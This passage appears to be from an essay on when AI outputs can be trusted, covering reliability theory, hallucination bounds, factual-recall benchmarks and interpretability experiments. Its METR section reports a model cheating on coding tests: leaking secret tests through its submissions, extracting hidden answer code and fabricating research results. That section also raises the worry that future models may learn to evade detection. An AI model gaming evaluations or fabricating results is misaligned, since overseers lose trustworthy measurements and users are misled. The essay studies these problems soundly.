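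Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three groups. Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates. Scientific practice concerns whether the concepts and theories built into an algorithm are sound. The social indicators include debate, replication and other ways a community comes to accept or reject results. He also defines reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs, so a track record is only evidence of reliability.

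Durán thinks accuracy is insufficient, and his main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs but does not show that the difference had anything to do with crime. Durán points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens also made accurate predictions, although it was fundamentally wrong about how the planets move.

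Some philosophers would still require more than reliability. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that only a reflective grasp of reasons produces knowledge, and that people who settle for reliable answers gradually lose the ability to justify what they believe. Hila does allow people who lack reasons for a claim to rely on others, provided they consistently assess the source's reliability. That condition seems right for the nurse as well. Hila also describes language models as transmitting information for which people have already established the reasons. This description is now dated, since it does not fit the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

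### The range of cases and rare serious errors

Every claim about reliability is relative to a range of cases. Stefan Buijsman, quoted in Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), argues that reliabilists need a method for determining that range. Without one, the same proof by a language model can count as an answer to a question, a piece of mathematics or a long argument in a little-studied field, and the model may have a different error rate for each category. This is the generality problem again, and it matters in practice because the user has to decide which rate to rely on.

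A system that is reliable in one range of conditions may also be unreliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The first Ariane 5 rocket is a clearer case. Its engineers reused software from Ariane 4 that converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The software had worked throughout Ariane 4's flights, but Ariane 5 flew differently and the value became too large. The rocket went off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

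In a 2020 lecture, Humphreys raised another objection, concerning errors that are too rare to affect an algorithm's overall accuracy but are very serious. Suppose that a face-recognition program has always identified the right suspect and then places an innocent person at a crime scene. Its accuracy has barely changed, yet Humphreys thinks that people should stop regarding it as reliable. Durán accepts that this is a real challenge and offers four replies:

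- Investigators should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic, but if it disappears, it may have been bad luck.
- When conditions change, users should suspend their trust instead of giving it up for good. A face-recognition program that fails when people wear masks may still be reliable on uncovered faces.
- Users may keep relying on an indicator of reliability until a better one undermines it, as theories about the causes of crime undermine facial measurements as a basis for predicting it.
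- The relevant community can scrutinise an output and overrule the algorithm. NarxCare, a program used to spot drug misuse, flagged a patient because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, and a doctor who checked her medical history could have noticed.

The first reply does not transfer well to language models, which usually generate words partly at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in twenty runs, a second run will probably look fine, even though the 5% error rate is stable. All four replies also concern what to do after someone has noticed an error, but an answer that nobody can check may show no sign of one.

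Humphreys's objection combines two issues: how serious an error is and what it shows about the method. Seriousness affects whether it is wise to act on an answer, but not how likely the answer is to be true. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for film recommendations and unacceptable for drug doses. A bizarre error, however, can be evidence about the method. If someone who has done a hundred multiplications correctly says that 12 times 12 is a negative number, she has probably not been multiplying in the way we assumed, and her past success becomes less reassuring.

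### What a track record supports

Suppose a user takes 300 of a system's answers at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, that is 4.9%. Higher error rates would make this result even less likely, so the user can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

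Checking takes a lot of time when it needs experts. First Proof's reviewers spent at least 1.2 reviewer-days per solution on average. The table shows how many reviewer-days different numbers of checks would take at that rate.

| Checks, all without an error | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence | Reviewer-days for research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 36 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 360 |
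| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,600 |

The limit applies only to the kind of task from which the user drew the sample. If 270 of the 300 answers were to easy questions, the user has only 30 checks on hard questions that found no error, and the error rate on those questions could be as high as 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the checks catch every error. If they catch only half, the limit for the whole sample doubles to about 2%. Nor does a limit on the error rate identify which answers are wrong. With an error rate of 1%, a user who relies on 10,000 answers will be wrong about 100 times.

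Within these limits, a track record can put the user of an opaque system in much the same position as the nurse. If she tests a fixed version of a model on a random sample of her own routine questions and finds it accurate, she has good reason to believe its next answer to such a question. If that answer is true because the model is reliable on such questions, most of the theories of knowledge would allow that she knows it.

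People often try to make up for imperfect checks by using two of them. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their failures are independent, the second will catch 90% of the errors the first missed, and together they will miss only 1%. If they always miss the same errors, together they will still miss 10%.

Most real pairs of checkers are only partly independent. Suppose both miss the same 5% of all errors, perhaps because they learned the same misconception, and their other failures are independent. Together they will miss about 5.3% of errors. A third checker with the same blind spot would reduce this only to 5.0%, whereas three fully independent checkers would miss 0.1%. A check by a different method, such as an experiment or a proof assistant, can therefore be worth more than several opinions from similar language models. The user's own opinion may not be independent either.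 Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "false confirmation" for cases in which a user takes a model's agreement as evidence even though both are wrong. Their paper presents a framework and does not measure how common this is.

All of this assumes that users see failures as well as successes. Suppose a company's system tries 1,000 open problems, solves 20, produces convincing but wrong proofs for 180 and produces no proof for the rest. If the company announces only the 20 solutions, readers see a perfect record. Anyone who mistook these 20 for a random sample of the system's attempts would conclude, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 86% of the time, when its true success rate is 2%. Someone who receives a new proof from the system would also want to know what share of its apparent proofs are correct. That share is 20 out of 200, or 10%, but readers cannot work it out from the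 announcements.

Selection can even produce a good record from pure luck. If 1,024 people guessed which of ten numbers are prime, as Ben in effect did, on average one would get all ten right. If only perfect scorers published their results, readers would see someone who had never made a mistake. Epoch AI's score for Astra on unsolved Erdős problems, two out of 68, is informative because it includes the number of problems attempted. An announcement that Astra had solved two open problems would have given a very different impression by leaving out the 66 it did not solve.

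### From tasks that people can check to tasks that they cannot

The calculations above do not help when nobody has checked any answers to a given kind of task. With no checks, (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 whatever the error rate is, so the record does not exclude even an error rate of 100%. A system might still be reliable on such tasks, and on Goldman's view its user might then have justified beliefs about them. But she would have no direct evidence that the system was reliable on them, and would have to infer this from its performance on tasks that people can check.

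That argument is weak partly because tasks people can check differ from tasks they cannot check in ways that affect reliability. People often cannot check an answer because the problem is long, unfamiliar or beyond what experts can do, and a system is likely to make more mistakes on such problems. Developers also have fewer correct answers to these problems to use in training.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the task is harder. For example, an automatic scorer might accept every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the system solves 80% of easy tasks, 1,000 attempts produce 800 correct answers and 10 wrong ones that pass, so only about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves 1% of hard tasks, 1,000 attempts produce 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones that pass, so 83% of the accepted answers are wrong.

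If developers use such a scorer for reinforcement learning on the hard tasks, most of the attempts they reward will be wrong. Training could then make the system better at satisfying the scorer without making it better at the task, even if nobody intends this. Volkswagen did something similar deliberately. In 2015 US regulators revealed that the company had installed software in diesel cars that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions mainly during the test.

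METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June as its flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). From the results, METR estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

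METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

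| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, which is METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model satisfies the scorer. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success under all three rules.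 METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. This may well be right, but METR reached its conclusion by extrapolating from the long-term trend and relying on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose product it was testing. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

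Coding is among the easiest kinds of work to check, and METR had access to the model's unedited written reasoning. A scientist who asks such a model to analyse her data will usually have less evidence for judging its answer. In its system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A fabricated result can convince a reader who cannot repeat the analysis, just as an exploit can pass an automatic test.

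People can still get some evidence of how reliable a system is on tasks they cannot check. Goldman pointed out that people who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can see whether the eclipse she predicted takes place. Similarly, users can record a system's answers to questions that nobody can answer yet and check them once the truth is known. This can take years, and by then the model will probably be obsolete.

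A faster method is to mix tasks with known answers among tasks that nobody can check. Success on the known tasks is then better evidence about the others, provided that the two kinds are similar and the system does not treat them differently. The second condition may be hard to meet, because METR observed that Sol often reasoned about its test environment. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. It believes ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

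## Test scores for solving problems compared with test scores for knowing facts

A person can work out whether 2,029 is prime by dividing, but she has to read or hear a stranger's birthday because it doesn't follow from anything else she knows. A language model without web access can state the birthday only if it appeared in the training text and the weights stored it well enough for the model to recall it. Researchers call facts that a model can state this way its parametric knowledge. Practice at reasoning cannot supply a date that was missing from the training text, so one would expect that a model could get much better at solving problems without knowing many more facts.

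### How true training text can lead to false statements

A model that doesn't know a fact could say so, but sometimes it guesses instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in autumn, when he was born. Kalai and colleagues attribute such hallucinations partly to pretraining and partly to the way developers grade models afterwards.

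Their argument about pretraining links generating valid statements to telling them apart from errors. It assumes that the training text contains no false statements. Among all plausible statements of some kind, such as every sentence that gives a certain person's birthday, let E be the number of errors. In a quiz on these statements, half the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this quiz because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as accepted if its probability is above 1/E and as rejected otherwise.

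The model can lose marks in two ways, and both imply that it generates errors:

- It may accept errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so a model that accepts a tenth of all the errors must generate errors more than a tenth of the time.
- It may reject valid statements. Suppose that the rejected ones make up a tenth of the training text. A model whose probabilities match the text overall also puts about a tenth of its probability on statements it rejects. Valid statements can take up very little of that tenth, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Errors take up the rest.

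Adding the two gives the main result:

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − V/E − δ

The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the quiz. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text made up of accepted statements and the total probability the model gives them. For birthdays, V/E is well below 1%. A model that has learned nothing about some group of people can only guess which of their supposed birthdays are real, so it gets half the quiz wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of more than 99%, minus δ.

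The bound is therefore informative only if δ is small, which pretraining tends to ensure. If the model gave the accepted statements too little probability overall, raising their probabilities together would fit the text better. A model with a large δ can escape the bound. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never says anything false, but it imitates human text very badly. Because such a model is possible, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate.

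### Facts that occur only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates a model's error rate on arbitrary facts from the training text alone. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The method estimates a 20% chance that her next bird will belong to a new species, because many species seen once suggest many others not seen yet. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of the birthdays a user might ask for are probably missing from the text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, because the text repeats it many times.

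The exact bound subtracts δ and two other corrections from the 20%. One is 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, and the other is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the bound is about 18%, minus δ. With 10,000 examples, the last correction alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier framework defines truth only by the documents. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that is not in Wikipedia. By that definition, it would have hallucinated if it had printed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before anyone else found it. The 2025 version allows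 "error" to mean a false statement, but its bound for facts seen once still assumes that the answers follow no pattern. That assumption is roughly true of birthdays but false of mathematics, so the bound does not limit what a model can derive.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Posttraining could teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way.

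"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that a test's instructions should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a correct answer should earn 1 point, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining should earn 0. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not match its formula.) If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%.

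Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of 40 others. If it answers all 100, it will get about 66 right and 34 wrong. If it answers only the 60, it will get about 54 right and 6 wrong. Answering everything scores higher under right-or-wrong grading, by 66 points to 54. Under the 75% rule, which deducts 3 points for each wrong answer, answering everything scores −36 and answering only the 60 scores 36.

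To do well under this rule, a model must be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the argument but covers only one model, and Vempala calls the work behind the argument entirely theoretical in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Developers can also reward abstention during training, regardless of how other people's benchmarks score it.

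### Reasoning and factual scores in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI published test results for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and their predecessor, o1. The tests included AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures.

| Model | AIME 2024, correct | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
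| o1 | 74.3% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 91.6% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 93.4% | 36% | 48% |

Of the three models, o4-mini was the best at mathematics but answered the fewest factual questions correctly. OpenAI attributed this to its smaller size, saying that smaller models have less knowledge of the world. Compared with o1, o3 gave more correct answers but also twice as many false ones. If both PersonQA columns are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 63%. The share answered correctly was 12 percentage points higher for o3, and the share answered falsely was 17 points higher. Under the 75% rule, o1 would have scored −1 out of 100 and o3 −40, although neither model was told that false answers would be penalized.

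SimpleQA Verified is a similar test, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers filtered and corrected from an older OpenAI set. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that 903 of the questions take only a single step. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model scored 95% on AIME 2025 without tools and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94%. On SimpleQA Verified, they scored 72.1% and 34.9%. The GPT-5.1 figures come from a competitor, but a gap as large as the one on SimpleQA Verified is unlikely to be an accident of testing.

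### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a larger benchmark that also measures abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The models work without web access and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

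The benchmark's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, so it doesn't measure how likely a given answer is to be false. In late 2025, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of 26%, but the answers they gave were right about equally often, 44% of the time for GPT-5 and 42% for Haiku. In one 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis listed a model with only about a billion weights as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question it could not answer.

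The table uses the published accuracies, net scores and hallucination rates to calculate figures a user would want to know. These calculated figures may be off by a few points because of rounding. The share in the fifth column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right, as a share of answers given | Score under the 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% | −109 |
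| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% | −50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% | −58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (early 2026) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 71% | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 45 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. They are not strictly comparable with the earlier figures, though Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on an earlier edition and 46 on this one. The company has published a tenth of the original questions, which could have leaked into training data, but across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

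Right-or-wrong grading would rank Claude Fable 5.1 above Gemini 4 Carbon, because Fable gets 68% of the questions right and Carbon gets 59%. Someone who has to act on an answer they can't check would be better off with Carbon, whose answers are wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 24% for Fable. Carbon's result also suggests that the incentives Kalai and colleagues describe are weaker than they fear, since Google released a model that often abstains while right-or-wrong benchmarks were still common. But abstaining can also mean fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in October, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

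### Whether the two kinds of score rise together

Scores on both kinds of test have risen from one generation of models to the next. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% in September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best models went from failing most of the math problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of them. The size of each rise depends on how hard the questions are, so these results do not show that reasoning improved faster than factual knowledge.

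Among models of the same generation, the two kinds of score are much less closely related. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5 on Tier 4 by almost ten percentage points. But in September, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 answered 65% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and Astra was not among the three most accurate entries. Astra still had the highest net score, 44, so it must have given fewer wrong answers than the Claude models that answered more questions correctly. The Tier 4 scores are OpenAI's own, and *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company changed several figures in the announcement after publishing it.

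Jackson and colleagues compared AA-Omniscience with an index of general ability that combines ten other tests. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience's factual questions. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranks below the leading ones on most tests, had one of the better net scores on AA-Omniscience. That score is partly due to declining to answer rather than to knowledge. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

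They also found that among models with published weights, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not have consistently lower hallucination rates. This makes sense if storing facts takes up capacity, while how often a model declines to answer depends on how developers train it. Reasoning scores are therefore a poor guide to how many facts a model stores, and an even poorer guide to how often its answers to factual questions are false.

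### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may still have stored the fact. Three studies from 2026 found that reasoning or further training can help a model state facts that it has stored but does not normally state, so problem-solving ability and factual recall are not wholly separate.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models that can answer with or without written reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simple questions from EntityQuestions, repeating each question up to 100 times. With reasoning, all three models answered more questions correctly at least once, in some cases nearly twice as many. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on the others, so the models were probably not just breaking hard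 questions into easy ones.

To find out why reasoning helped, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The model's single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated sentence, and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning, so the extra computation apparently helped even when the words were meaningless. The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of many attempts was right. By that measure, giving the model a short list of related facts from its own reasoning, without the answer, recovered most of the benefit. For instance, the model at first failed to name the tenth king of Nepal but succeeded after listing the previous nine.

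Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every factual claim in the written reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one claim was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained in comparisons of attempts at the same question.

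However, a correct answer among 100 attempts may be a lucky guess. A hundred random guesses at a birthday have a 24% chance of including the right date, and a user who doesn't know the date cannot tell which guess is right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. The researchers asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, eight times per question, with and without reasoning. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it more than half the time without reasoning when shown the text that precedes it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions without that text. For one fact, two of these questions asked where the band Oasis played its first concert, and the other two asked which band played its first concert at that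 club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, but only 11 to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning also made the models more consistent across attempts, which is hard to explain by luck.

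Some of the gap between storing and knowing comes from how the two are defined. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of the two storage tests 99% of the time but all four knowledge tests only 66% of the time. Other findings do not depend on these definitions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited articles and could directly recall 84.6% of those it had stored. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited articles but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. Models were also worse at naming the band from the club than the club from the band, but not when they could choose from a list.

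In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer factual questions without written reasoning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The researchers removed test questions about facts that also occurred in the training questions, so that the models could not learn the answers during training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. A model with 72 billion weights improved from 35% to 50%.

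When Yang and colleagues let the models try each question 256 times, the untrained versions did nearly as well as the trained ones. Training had mostly turned answers that the models rarely gave into their usual ones. On SimpleQA, where the small models started at 4 to 5%, training brought no real gain, probably because correct answers came up too rarely to be rewarded. The main results are also accuracies under the kind of reward that Kalai and colleagues criticise, so they cannot show whether the trained models gave more wrong answers to questions they would previously have declined.

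All three studies concern facts that the models had probably stored already. Wikipedia is a prominent part of most training text, so the high storage rates that Calderon and colleagues found may not apply to the specialist facts in AA-Omniscience. If a model never stored a fact, neither reasoning nor reinforcement learning of this kind can recover it, and the argument from facts seen once still applies.

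### What web search changes

A model with web search does not need to have stored a fact if someone has published it and the model can find it. For example, it can look up a birthday that its training text never contained. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations.

The system still has to recognise that it should search. Suppose that Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon searched only in the cases listed as "neither" in the table above, and that every search succeeded. Fable would then answer 78% of the questions correctly and Carbon about 95%, although Fable had recalled more facts on its own. This calculation is idealised, since developers can also make a model search before every answer, but it shows why knowing when to abstain becomes more valuable once a model can look things up. Stored knowledge also remains useful because, as Jackson and colleagues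 point out, a model that does not recognise an acronym will have trouble searching for it.

Right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. Search also may not help with errors that missing facts don't cause. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling out the word.

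The main advantage of search for readers is that the system can name the page it relied on. A reader can open the page, check whether it supports the answer and judge whether its author is likely to know. She is then trusting mostly the page, which may itself be wrong. No such page exists for a problem that nobody has solved.

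## Experiments on what lies behind a model's correct answers

Ann and Carla both scored ten out of ten on the prime-number test, Ann from memory and Carla by dividing. To tell which method each used, a teacher could ask whether 2,029 is prime, since that number is not on Ann's key. She could also read their scratch paper, ask how they got their answers, or ask them to define a prime number and apply the definition. Researchers have tried versions of all these tests on AI systems. They either change the task so that different methods would give different answers, or measure what happens inside the network.

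### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that fitting ellipses cannot solve. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match.

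The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on a planet instead of its position. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. To find the rule behind the network's answers, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five random samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out the distance. The researchers also ran the search on predictions from a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law all five times.

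The orbit of a planet much lighter than its sun does not by itself reveal the force on the planet, because the path is the same whatever the planet's mass. To make the task possible, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from every test system in the further training. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a nonsensical formula. The five formulas suggest that no single simple law produced the answers. They are not evidence of five laws inside the network, because a search for a formula behind erratic numbers will find a different one each time.

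In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how positions had been encoded. Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of the bins was too rough to work out distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

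This makes sense mathematically. If a planet was at **a** and is now at **b**, then after another short time step it will be at roughly 2**b** − **a**, plus its acceleration times the square of the time step. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to compute something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. However, two positions were enough only because every sun in this experiment pulled equally strongly. In the original experiment the suns differed in mass, so two positions would not have been enough to work out the pull. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law. The network with 100 positions, whose method resembled Kepler's, predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing by score would have picked it.

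### Networks that learn the structure of a task

Some networks do learn a method like Carla's. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorised the training examples and later began to solve sums it had not seen. The researchers examined its weights and found that it represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such mechanisms show that models can learn the rule behind a whole class of cases, which the paper calls principled understanding.

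The results for the board game Othello are mixed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves. They could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and altering that activity changed the moves it predicted. Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network whose top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then randomly assigned each board a 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same output for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. By this measure, the network did no better than an untrained one. It also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart.

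But when Vafa and colleagues trained the same network to say which colour had more pieces, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught it a good deal about the board. Whether a network counts as having a model of its task therefore depends partly on what researchers ask it to do with that model.

These small networks were not trained on physics books, so they may be a poor guide to large language models. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text surely included Newton's law. The models were given 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of their answers were poor, although the task was solvable. In the sample prompt, the force times the squared distance is about 0.0212 at both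 of the early points given, so the force at the last position, 25.6 units from the sun, should be about 0.0000323. The forces were labelled "outcomes" in the prompt, with no explanation of what they were, so the test measures whether a model recognises where a law applies, not whether it can state or use the law.

Newer models can fail in this way too. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), language models took part in auctions in which the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to them. Claude Sonnet 5 did this under the original rules, but when the researchers restated the rules as a menu, its bids were off by almost $9 on average. In 145 of its written plans, mostly under the restated rules, it derived the best strategy for a different auction, in which the winner pays her own bid and bidders should therefore bid less than the item is worth to them. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini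 bid correctly under both descriptions. Testing only the original wording would not have distinguished Claude Sonnet 5 from these models.

### Defining a concept and using it

An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus for the same reason. A model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would, and so define them correctly but still fail to write one. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

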